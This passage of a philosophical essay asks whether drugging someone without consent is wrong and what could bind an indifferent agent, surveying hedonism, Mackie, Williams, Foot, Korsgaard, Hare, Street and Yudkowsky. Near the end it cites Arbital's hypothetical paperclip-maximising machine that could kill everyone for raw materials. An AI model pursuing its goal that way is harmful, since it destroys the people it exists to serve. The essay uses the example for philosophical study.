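Gloor's main complaint is that "pleasure is good" can mean two things. It can mean that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that we often come to want it. Hardly anyone denies this, but it is too vague to settle what we should do. It can also mean that we should maximise pleasure. On this reading, it would be a mistake not to value every pleasure, no state of mind without pleasure is desirable in itself, and more pleasure is always better. Plenty of people deny that. Gloor suspects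 that hedonists get us to agree to the vague claim and then proceed as if we had agreed to the demanding one.

He argues that introspection couldn't establish the demanding claim, because it shows how pleasure feels, not how everyone should treat it throughout their lives. He uses himself as a counterexample. If only his own life were at stake, he would choose a short, easy life over millions of happy years earned through a great deal of hard work. He isn't lazy, since he works hard for other people and for his relationships. He also doesn't think pleasure feels any different to him than to a hedonist. People who assume that everyone must share their response to pleasure may be mistaking a fact about themselves for a fact about pleasure.

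Sinhababu has a good answer to part of this. He bases his claim that *only* pleasure is good on the unreliability of our other moral beliefs, not on introspection. He also thinks introspection shows more than Gloor's vague claim, because when a pleasure grows stronger, we notice that things have got better. And he expects hedonism to feel wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion still looks real after we know the truth. On his view, Gloor's reluctance to work for a happier future is therefore not evidence against hedonism.

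But this makes the theory hard to test. Sinhababu credits introspection when someone attends to their pleasure and finds it good, but he can always blame another process when they see no reason to seek more. He may be right about guilt and sex, where the other process is easy to identify. It is less clear what has distorted the judgement of a calm person who has enough pleasure and would rather finish her book.

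Gloor also objects that the appeal to disagreement assumes moral realism. Unless a single answer is correct for both Telemachus and his modern critics, their disagreement doesn't show that anyone is mistaken. Without assuming realism, we have no particular reason to look for a moral theory everybody could agree on, and hedonism's simplicity loses much of its appeal.

Sinhababu openly assumes realism, so his argument can't persuade people who reject it. It can still trouble a neighbour who accepts realism and expects it to support her. His *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* gives another argument, which doesn't begin with disagreement. He defines the good as what should please every possible being with moral feelings. A feeling such as hope should be accurate, and he argues that it can be accurate for all these beings only if it resembles its object, as a portrait resembles a face.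 Hope is pleasant, so the object it accurately represents is pleasure. This is ingenious, but resemblance is a strange test for feelings, because a man's fear of a charging bull seems entirely accurate even if the bull isn't frightened.

One of Gloor's readers defended hedonism more simply, by imagining a world filled with machines that did nothing but torture conscious beings. He thought it would be about as bad as a world could be, even if the victims had no plans or preferences to frustrate. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks suffering is bad only when it goes against a person's wishes. But the man with the coffee wasn't suffering, and the example doesn't show that nothing else matters.

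### Whether the hedonist has to use force

Carlsmith imagines a hedonist, Allan, who acts on his beliefs. His neighbour Phoebe is a physicist with a loving family, and she doesn't want to live in an experience machine. After ten psychologists declare her to be of sound mind, she signs a public statement refusing the machine, then signs another before a notary and hangs it on her front door. Allan has been reading philosophy and knows that the machine would be more pleasant. He drugs Phoebe in her sleep, puts her in a machine, and leaves her family with an android they can't tell from her. Wendell, who lives across the street, sees everything and wants to break the machine open with an axe. He wants to do this because Phoebe refused, without considering whether her life has got worse.

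Rawlette doesn't want people to behave like Allan. She points out that we can't calculate all the effects of what we do, so we usually get better results by following general rules. Rules also help us predict one another's behaviour. And if zealous utilitarians kept interfering in people's lives, nobody would bother to make long-term plans. She therefore thinks hedonists should respect rights unless it is overwhelmingly clear that breaking them would do much more good. Her example of such an exception is killing one innocent person when this is almost certain to save 10,000 others.

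In practice this would stop nearly everyone who wanted to drug people for their own good. It would not clearly stop the government in jefftk's story, whose case for wiring a million holdouts may be as clear as such cases get. Rawlette could say that the fear of such a government would do enormous damage, but this reply wouldn't work if the government wired people secretly. Her rules protect the woman only because breaking them usually makes people unhappy.

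Doubt about hedonism might protect her better. Sinhababu says we should doubt other moral claims rather than deny them, and he concludes only that pleasure is *probably* the sole good. The wire would give the woman another 140 points of happiness over her life. Suppose that overriding her refusal, if it is wrong, is as bad as losing 1,000 points. A hedonist who weighs the risks should then leave her alone if he thinks there is more than a 14% chance that overriding her is wrong. According to Sinhababu, when all we know about a belief is its source, our confidence in it should match the share of that source's beliefs that are true. So even if moral intuition is wrong 80% of the time, the intuition that overriding her is wrong would deserve 20% confidence, which is enough to protect her.

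These figures are invented, and Sinhababu could reply that intuition has also led people to force others for their own good, so some of the risks cancel out. Still, someone impressed by the history of moral error would be rash to override a million people's refusals because of his own moral theory. The protection for those people weakens as he becomes more confident in it, and at 95% confidence he would drug them.

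A hedonist could also hold that happiness is the only good but that we may not force it on anyone. Sinhababu accepts that this is coherent, because an act could conceivably be wrong despite having the best consequences. But he thinks we have no reliable evidence that such duties exist, and that philosophers believe in them partly because they look at each case from the position of the person who acts. In a standard example, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a sixth in front of it. If you were one of the six but didn't know which, your chance of dying would be 17% if the bystander pushed and 83% if he didn't. Sinhababu concludes that you should hope he pushes.

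This works because all six want to live. It doesn't carry over to the town's water, where the residents want different things. A woman who cares most about making her own decisions would hope the officials leave the water alone, even if she expected the drug to cheer her up. To say she should hope for something else, Sinhababu has to assume that only happiness matters.

Other hedonists can accept a duty not to use force, but they have to explain how they know about it. They can't find it by attending to their pleasures, so presumably they rely on the ordinary judgement that it is wrong to drug someone who has refused. But people also judge that friendship and knowledge are good for their own sake. A hedonist who trusts ordinary judgement about the duty needs a special reason to distrust these other judgements.

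### What objectivity leaves open

Realists can disagree about whether drugging people without asking them is morally forbidden or morally required, and so can people who reject realism. Blackburn can condemn the doctor while being an expressivist, whereas Smart held a similar view of moral principles and was a utilitarian. So even if someone proved that moral truths don't depend on our approval, the neighbour still wouldn't know whether the doctor had done wrong.

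Realism could even make the woman who refused the wire less safe. Gloor notes that hedonists who regard their view as a personal ideal needn't want to override other people's strongest convictions, since they don't think those people are making a mistake. A realist hedonist does think the woman is mistaken. Mill would still tell him to leave her alone, but the hedonist has to find a reason to do so within his own theory.

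If the neighbour wants her verdict to hold whatever anyone approves of, she has to show that there is a moral truth about the case and that it supports her verdict. For instance, it might be true that people have authority over their own minds even when using it makes them less happy. She would have to argue for this from judgements about cases like Phoebe's, the sort of judgements Sinhababu distrusts. She and Sinhababu might also both find that moral truth gives people who don't care about it little reason to act. Sinhababu follows Foot's 1972 paper in separating moral truth from reasons for action, so even if he is right that pleasure is the only good, the doctor needn't have any reason to promote it.

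## Someone who would drug others and does not care: what could bind him

Suppose the neighbour wins every argument and persuades the doctor too. He agrees that the man with the coffee never consented and would have objected, and that drugging him was wrong. Then he fills another vial for his two o'clock appointment because he finds it interesting to watch the drug take effect. When she reminds him of what he admitted, he says he remembers but doesn't care.

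She can report him, and fear of losing his licence may give him a reason to stop. But that reason depends on him wanting to keep his licence, and it disappears if nobody can catch him. She would like to say that he has a reason to stop whatever his aims, because otherwise morality seems to have the least authority over the people who most need restraining.

### Mackie's doubt that anything could bind him

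The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that people ordinarily take morality to have this kind of authority, but that nothing has it. In *Inventing Right and Wrong*, he uses Plato to show how much they are assuming. Plato would have trusted philosopher-kings with unchecked power because he thought that knowing the Form of the Good would by itself make them pursue it, whatever else they wanted. The doctor, unlike these rulers, seems to know what is right without caring about it.

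A set of lecture notes, *Mackie’s Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), gives the argument the same form as an argument against phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released:

1. If there were moral values, they would be objectively prescriptive, which means that they would have a demand for action built into them.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
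3. So there are no moral values.

Mackie supported the second step by saying that such values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them.

"Prescriptive" could mean that a value moves everyone who recognises it. The doctor would then be a counterexample, but many people would conclude only that moral knowledge doesn't guarantee motivation. *The Argument from Queerness* describes another version, in which a prescriptive value would give the doctor a reason to stop even if stopping would achieve nothing he wanted. The objection is that such reasons have no intelligible source outside our desires.

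A common reply is that moral reasons have "companions in guilt", other reasons that also hold regardless of what people want. If an X-ray shows that a patient's arm is broken, the doctor has reason to believe it is broken, even if he would rather go to lunch. If reasons for belief can hold in this way, perhaps reasons for action can too. A follower of Mackie could answer that the X-ray is evidence about the arm and doesn't oblige anyone to care about the truth. The comparison makes it harder to dismiss moral reasons merely for being strange, but it doesn't show that the doctor has any.

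Although philosophers usually call Mackie an error theorist, his view may have been milder. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counts 46 places in one chapter where Mackie denies that there are objective values, and none where he denies that there are moral values. Mackie also spent much of the book working out what is right and wrong, which would be odd if he thought nothing was. On Berker's reading, he believed that people make morality rather than discover it. He could then call the doctor's act wrong, but not claim that a demand to refrain was built into the act itself.

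### Williams on what the doctor wants

Bernard Williams, Smart's co-author, doubted that reasons of the kind the neighbour wants could exist. In *Internal and external reasons*, he calls a claim about someone's reasons internal if it is true only when the person has some motive that the act would serve. People can be wrong about their internal reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic may think he has a reason to drink what is in a bottle, but he has none if the bottle contains petrol.

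Williams counted loyalties, projects and habits of feeling among a person's motives, and he thought they could change. Someone can gain or lose a desire by imagining more concretely what satisfying it would be like. So the doctor may have a reason to stop that he hasn't noticed. Perhaps he wants his daughter to be able to trust her own doctor, or has never imagined finding out that his good mood came from a drug someone else had given him. A real doctor quite likely has some reason of this kind.

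But suppose none of it works on him. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of reflection would make him want to join. If his family still say he has a reason, they must mean an external one, which doesn't depend on his motives. Williams argued against such reasons roughly as follows:

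1. If something is a reason for acting, it must be able to explain why somebody acted.
2. An external reason can't do this alone, because Owen would have it even if nothing moved him to join.
3. It could explain his joining only if he came to believe in it and gained a new motive.
4. He would have to reach that belief by reasoning well, since stirring speeches could also produce it.
5. But reasoning towards a new motive has to start from the motives he already has, and if it could lead him from those to the new one, the reason was internal after all.

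Williams thought the neighbour could still sensibly call the doctor cruel or selfish, or say that things would be better if he stopped. He used "bluff" only for the further suggestion that the doctor is irrational. Owen's case supports Williams because most readers side with Owen, yet his family could use the same words about him that the neighbour uses about the doctor. The neighbour will reply that consent matters and family honour doesn't. That may be true, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the doctor's reasoning.

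The fifth step is questionable. If good reasoning led everyone to morality, whatever their motives, everyone would have an internal reason to be moral. Korsgaard made this point in 1986, and in her own theory she tries to show how that reasoning would go.

### Foot's volunteers

In 1972, Foot thought morality could do without this authority. In her view, people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and the doctor needn't be defeating any of his. She compared people's feeling that they *have* to do what is right with the sensation of falling, which someone can have without actually falling, and thought strict moral teaching might explain the feeling.

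Foot's opponents objected that a moral person does what is right because it is right, not from an ulterior motive. She traced this worry partly to Kant's belief that people seek their own happiness in everything they do except when acting from duty. Once we drop that belief, we can see that someone can act on what he wants without an ulterior motive. He may help others because he cares about them, or refuse to deceive his neighbours because he wants to live openly with them.

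People might also stop caring. Foot pointed out that during the siege of Leningrad, the citizens' defence against the Germans depended entirely on their loyalty to the city, and they didn't seem troubled that this loyalty was contingent. She suggested that moral people think of themselves as volunteers "banded together to fight for liberty and justice". On this view, the neighbour can condemn the doctor and stop him, but the doctor isn't one of the volunteers. Many people find this unsatisfying because volunteers can resign, and they don't think anyone can resign from the duty not to drug people. To explain why the doctor can't, they need a theory that gives morality more authority than Foot did.

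### Divine command

On the divine command theory, an act is wrong because God forbids it. A believer can argue that God has authority over everyone and forbids us to drug people without asking, so the doctor must stop whether he cares or not. Mackie, an atheist, accepted that if this theory were true, there would be objectively prescriptive moral truths, according to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 8.3.1, "Evolution and Anti-Realism"*.

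Even if the theory is true, God may not forbid the drug. No scripture mentions it, and believers disagree about how to apply scripture to cases it doesn't mention. The eighteenth-century clergyman William Paley taught that God wills the happiness of his creatures, and that we can discover God's will by asking which acts promote that happiness. A follower of Paley might conclude that God approves of the doctor putting the drug in the coffee.

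Plato raised a deeper problem in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can likewise ask whether God forbids drugging people because it is wrong, or whether it is wrong because God forbids it. In the first case, something else makes it wrong, such as the deception, and the neighbour could have appealed to that directly. In the second, God had no moral reason to forbid it, and drugging people would have been a duty if he had commanded it. Yudkowsky's *Could Anything Be Right?* similarly asks what would make something wholly outside human concerns a morality, and not just a stone tablet with "Thou shalt murder" written on it.

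In the 1970s, the American philosopher Robert Adams replied that wrongness consists in disobeying the commands of a *loving* God. A loving God wouldn't command cruelty for its own sake, and Adams thought that if God did command it, disobeying wouldn't be wrong. This helps with cruelty but not much with the drug, because Paley's God is loving too. It also relies on the goodness of love, which can't come from a command. Adams later held that God's nature is the standard of goodness, so goodness depends on God but not on his commands.

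The doctor might believe all this and still not care what God wants. A warning about hell gives him an excellent reason to stop, but like the threat to his licence, it depends on his wanting to avoid the punishment. For the command to bind him whatever his aims, God's authority must give him a reason by itself. Williams would ask how such a reason differs from the one Owen's family claim the doctor has.

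### Non-natural realism

Enoch's version of realism offers this authority without God. *Robust realism* describes his view that there are irreducible truths about what we ought to do or have reason to do, and that these truths don't depend on anyone's mind or responses. He distinguishes this from naturalist realism, which holds that moral facts are ultimately ordinary natural facts.

Besides the coin toss, Enoch's main argument for such truths concerns deliberation. When the doctor wonders whether to retire early, he is looking for the choice that makes most sense, rather than just waiting to see what he will want. He seems to assume that there is such a choice. Physicists believe in electrons because they need them to explain the world. Enoch thinks we are equally entitled to believe in irreducible truths about reasons, because we need those truths to decide what to do and can't give up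 making decisions.

This argument applies to the doctor, because he makes decisions too. But at most it shows that some answers are correct, not that the correct answer is to leave his patients' coffee undrugged, and a hedonist realist could accept every step. A sceptic can also say that deliberating requires less than Enoch thinks, since the doctor may only be trying to work out what he would want after thinking it over.

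Arbital mocks non-natural wrongness as an invisible tag attached to certain acts. It objects that we couldn't perceive such tags, that we would have no obvious reason to care about them, and that moving them around couldn't make murdering children right. A realist can answer that a reason isn't a tag. If the doctor has a reason to stop, then asking why he should care is asking for a reason to do what he already has reason to do.

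The American philosopher Sharon Street raised a more serious problem in 2006. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, for instance by favouring parents who cared for their children. If it did this regardless of any independent moral truths, our values would match those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. The realist could say that our ancestors survived because they detected those truths, but biologists can explain parental care without mentioning them. Enoch replies that survival is itself at least somewhat good, so selection would have pushed us towards some true beliefs about value. This would explain the match only if we already accept that survival is somewhat good, which selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true.

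Realism might also be true without giving the neighbour what she wanted from it. *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) discusses two communities that treat different words as basic. If properties are plentiful enough, each community's word can stand for a real property, and the two can disagree only about whose distinction is more natural. Clarke-Doane thinks deciding what to do differs from science in this respect. The doctor could admit that his act is wrong in our sense, point out that it isn't "wrong" in some other community's sense, and ask which sense he should act on. Learning that our word picks out the more natural property wouldn't help him much.

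### Whether realism forgets the victim

Some critics think moral realism is itself morally objectionable. In *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, Blanchard (2019) reconstructs one such argument, which begins with a series of questions. If we ask the neighbour why the doctor did wrong, she says he never asked the man. If we ask why that matters, she says people have authority over their own minds. If we ask why again, the realist adds that an independent moral reality makes it so.

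Erdur thinks this last answer is a moral mistake. In her view, genocide is wrong because of the suffering and loss, whether or not an independent reality confirms it. Realists accuse subjectivists of making wrongness depend on our attitudes instead of on what happens to the victims. Erdur thinks it is just as bad to make wrongness depend on an independent reality, as realists do. She thinks the neighbour should stop before giving the last answer, because the neighbour has made her best case by then.

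Blanchard replies that the last "why" changes the subject. If you ask Newton why an object stays at rest, he can tell you that no force has acted on it and cite the law of inertia. If he adds that an independent reality makes the law true, he is telling you what sort of thing he thinks a law is, not giving another reason that competes with the absence of force. Likewise, the realist can say that the man's lack of consent is the reason, and that realism is a theory of what it is for something to be a reason. This seems to answer Erdur well, since the neighbour can be a realist and still object only on the man's behalf.

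In his 2019 paper "Immoral Realism", the philosopher Max Khan Hayward argues that non-natural realists must admit you could be right about every natural fact concerning your partner and still be wrong that your partner matters. He thinks it would be a moral betrayal to make your concern for your partner depend on a further, non-natural fact.

Matthew Bedke turns the worry into a dilemma. Suppose the neighbour is a realist of this kind and gets powerful evidence that there are no non-natural facts. If she concludes that there was nothing wrong with drugging the man, she has let an abstract metaphysical discovery end her concern for him, which seems immoral. If she doesn't draw that conclusion, she seems irrational, because she had believed that nothing could be wrong without such facts.

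Enoch answers that people can reasonably believe an "if" statement without being prepared to draw its conclusion when they learn that its condition is true. The neighbour believes that if she has no brain, she has no thoughts. But if a scan showed that her skull was empty, she would give up that belief rather than conclude that she had no thoughts. Similarly, if she learned that there were no non-natural facts, she could give up her belief that wrongness requires them and go on condemning the doctor.

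Bedke responds that the problem can arise in degrees. If the evidence makes her even slightly less sure that the doctor did wrong, her concern for the man still depends a little on that evidence. *(Im)moral theorizing?* suggests that realists could approach metaethics in a way that stops evidence about their theories from affecting such judgements. That would protect her concern, but it also suggests that she was relying all along on what happened to the man, and that the non-natural facts made little difference to her.

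### Natural goodness

Foot gave up her 1972 view. In a later paper quoted in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she said she had assumed that reasons must depend on desires. She admitted her critics were right that she had made right and wrong objective but still treated rationality as subjective. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she looked for moral authority in facts about human life.

Foot began with plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots, so one with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats the kill but never joins the hunt is defective too. These judgements depend on how the species lives, not on what anyone approves of. Human beings live by cooperating and need to trust one another even when nobody can check, so an untrustworthy person has a defective will. Foot then argued that acting well is part of acting rationally. On her view, the doctor therefore has a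 reason to stop, and his failure to recognise it is part of his defect.

One of her examples closely resembles the case of the man with the coffee. The explorer Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay had promised a servant in the Malay Archipelago never to photograph him, because the servant believed that a photograph would take something out of him. Maclay once found him asleep and could have taken the picture without his ever knowing, but he kept his promise. Foot also recalled hearing about a patient, perhaps after a lobotomy, who was perfectly happy picking up leaves all day. She thought it would be strange to suppose that the kindest of fathers would arrange such an operation for a normal child. Her view therefore clearly condemns the secret dose and the World State's hatchery, but it gives less reason to object to a harmless drug that someone asks for.

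The philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It might accept that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why it should join in if it can eat without hunting. The doctor can likewise accept that people need trust and point out that some will remain after his experiments. Foot would reply that the doctor is asking for a reason to act rationally, and that there is no further reason to give. Following the American philosopher Warren Quinn, she asked why rationality should matter so much if it is only skill in getting what we want, however shameful. This is a good question for anyone who admires rationality, but the doctor can say that he never claimed it mattered so much.

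### Korsgaard's argument from the doctor's own agency

Korsgaard tries to find the authority in the doctor's own point of view. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in how they see themselves, for example as a doctor, a father or a citizen.
3. They need to see themselves in some such way because they are reflective beings who can't act without reasons.
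4. So anyone who treats his own reasons as good ones must value himself as a reflective being. Korsgaard calls this valuing his humanity.
5. Reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so people can share them.
6. So he must value the humanity of other people too.

If this argument works, the doctor can't treat his curiosity as a reason while ignoring his patients' reasons to refuse. It would rule out the secret dose, because that bypasses in his patients the same capacity he must value in himself. It would also show how to get from any set of motives to morality, which Williams thought nobody could do.

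Critics often object to the fifth step. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, but she doesn't see that as a reason to help him. Similarly, the doctor could value his own power to choose and understand that his patients value theirs, without valuing theirs himself. Korsgaard replies by imagining that a stranger torments you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. She thinks he can't hear this as mere noise. If he would object in your place, he has to see that you have a reason to object and that it is a reason for him to stop. This is persuasive about some tormentors, who feel embarrassed when their victims speak up. But the doctor could recognise that his patients have a reason to object and still deny that it gives him a reason to stop.

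G. A. Cohen raised a different problem, about a Mafioso who sees himself as a man of honour and so feels bound to kill when his code requires it. Korsgaard accepts that he has an obligation of a sort, but thinks that reflecting further on his humanity would require him to abandon the role. That answer depends on the rest of her argument. Enoch adds that the doctor might not care about being an agent in her sense, and could be content to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things without the commitments. Her defenders say that he can't escape agency, because even giving it up would be something he did for a reason. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game doesn't by itself give you a reason to follow its rules.

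### Hare and the victim's position

The English philosopher R. M. Hare would have questioned whether the doctor really thinks he is doing wrong. Hare's universal prescriptivism holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is prescribing that nobody do it, themselves included. On this view, when the doctor cheerfully says "it's wrong" and carries on, he must be using the word to report what other people condemn.

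Hare also held that moral judgements are universal. If the doctor says he may drug his patient, he has to say the same about an exactly similar case in which he is the patient. On this view, a moral claim is a kind of preference that a person must be able to hold for every position, including the victim's.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare turned this into a method. The doctor imagines being the patient and having the patient's desires. Hare thought the doctor couldn't fully understand how much the patient minds being drugged without coming to want, just as strongly, not to be drugged if he were in the patient's position. The doctor now has two conflicting preferences of his own and must follow the stronger. If his curiosity has a strength of 10 and the patient's objection a strength of 40, he can't prescribe the dose.

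But the drug may change this result by changing what the patient wants. If the dose will leave him strongly attached to his contentment for forty years, the doctor has to imagine those preferences too. Hare gave much more weight to what people will want at a given time than to what they now want for that time, so his method could favour the dose. He would still have told doctors to follow firm rules against deceiving patients, because people miscalculate, especially in their own favour. Like Rawlette's rules, these protect the patient only indirectly.

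The doctor also has two ways to escape. He could be a fanatic, so devoted to the drug that he would prescribe it even for himself in the patient's place. Hare had earlier discussed a Nazi who sincerely wanted to die if he turned out to be Jewish, but thought such people were extremely rare. The doctor could also stop making moral judgements altogether. Hare accepted that such an amoralist is consistent. He argued only that anyone raising a child for the child's own good wouldn't raise it to be an amoralist, because decent people generally do better in life. That gives the doctor a reason to be decent only if he wants to do well in life.

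Hare thought nothing was missing here. He argued that a world with objective values would be no different from a world without them if people in both cared about the same things. Mackie replied that in the first world something would back up people's concerns, and they could acquire a concern just by finding something out. In that world the doctor has failed to discover something, while in the other he can only have a change of heart. Mackie also denied that being universal makes a judgement objective. Someone can apply his prescriptions to everyone, including himself, and still recognise that prescribing is just something he does.

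### Street's coherent Caligula

Street, who posed the problem about natural selection, accepts that someone who would drug others and does not care may have no reason not to do it, a conclusion Foot, Korsgaard and Enoch all try to avoid. She is a constructivist, and thinks that what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from his own values together with the facts. He can be wrong about this if he overlooks a fact or fails to notice that two of his values conflict. Valuing anything at all also involves some requirements. For example, a man who says he wants to build a house but is indifferent to every step involved doesn't really want to build it. But Street doesn't think that valuing something commits anyone to caring about other people.

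Street considers the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of an imaginary Caligula. This version of the Roman emperor wants above all to make others suffer, knows all the facts, and has perfectly coherent values. She accepts that he has no reason to stop.

Most people find it very hard to believe that the imaginary Caligula has no reason to stop. Street answers that such a person would be much stranger than we realise. The real Caligula presumably had other attachments, which might have given him reasons to be less cruel, and we may be picturing someone more like him when we insist that the imaginary one must have a reason to stop. We may make the same mistake about the doctor, since a man who sincerely cares about other people's moods but about nothing that counts against drugging them would be very unusual. Even if he had no reason to stop, everyone else would still have good reasons to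 prevent him from drugging people.

A realist won't think this is enough. He thinks that Caligula is wrong, though he never expected to change Caligula's mind by saying so, and that torturing people would be a mistake even for someone whose values all supported it. Street can agree that torture is horrible by almost any human being's standards, but she can't say that Caligula is overlooking a reason of his own against it, which is the main thing many people want to say.

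### An act can be wrong even if no argument moves the agent

The neighbour could also stop treating "it's wrong" as a claim about the doctor's reasons. Yudkowsky takes this position, and Arbital explains it with an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine could kill everyone for raw materials without making any mistake of fact or logic. It wouldn't disagree with us about what is right, but it wouldn't be trying to do it.

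Arbital rejects two ways to keep the requirement that a valid moral argument be able to persuade everyone. The first is to conclude that there are no valid moral arguments, but that wouldn't change what the machine did either. The second is to insist that any reasonable mind would see that paperclips are pointless, even though nobody can find an error in the machine's reasoning. Arbital regards this as a word game that could mislead people who build AI.

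On this view, the doctor can know that he does wrong without having any reason to stop, much as he could in Foot's 1972 paper. Since Yudkowsky thinks that our own concerns fix what "wrong" means, the doctor's indifference doesn't count against the neighbour's verdict. But why should our concerns fix it? One reader of *Could Anything Be Right?* argued that moral feelings written into our DNA are just as arbitrary as a commandment on a stone tablet, since we discover both rather than choose them. Yudkowsky in effect answers that we have to start from some of our own judgements even to complain that something is arbitrary. He may be right, but this answer doesn't address the doctor, who isn't complaining that anything is arbitrary.

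The table sets out what each system claims about the wrongness of drugging someone, not whether its arguments succeed.

| System | Independent of the person's wishes | Independent of approval | Binding whatever one's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot in 1972 | Depends on the moral rules | Yes | No |
| Divine command | Yes, if God forbids the drug even to people who want it | Independent of human approval, but not of God's will | Yes, if God's authority gives reasons without threats |
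| Non-natural realism | Depends on what the moral truths are | Yes | Yes |
| Natural goodness | Sometimes, since people can want what is bad for human beings | Yes | Yes |
| Korsgaard | Perhaps, if people have duties to themselves | Yes | Yes, for anyone who acts for reasons |
| Hare | No, because the verdict depends on the preferences of everyone affected | Partly, because approval counts only if a person can hold it for every position | No, because the amoralist can opt out |
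| Street | Depends on the values of the person judging | Independent of passing approval, but not of a person's deeper values | No |
| Yudkowsky | Depends on what our concerns imply | Independent of any approval a pill could produce, but not of our actual concerns | No |
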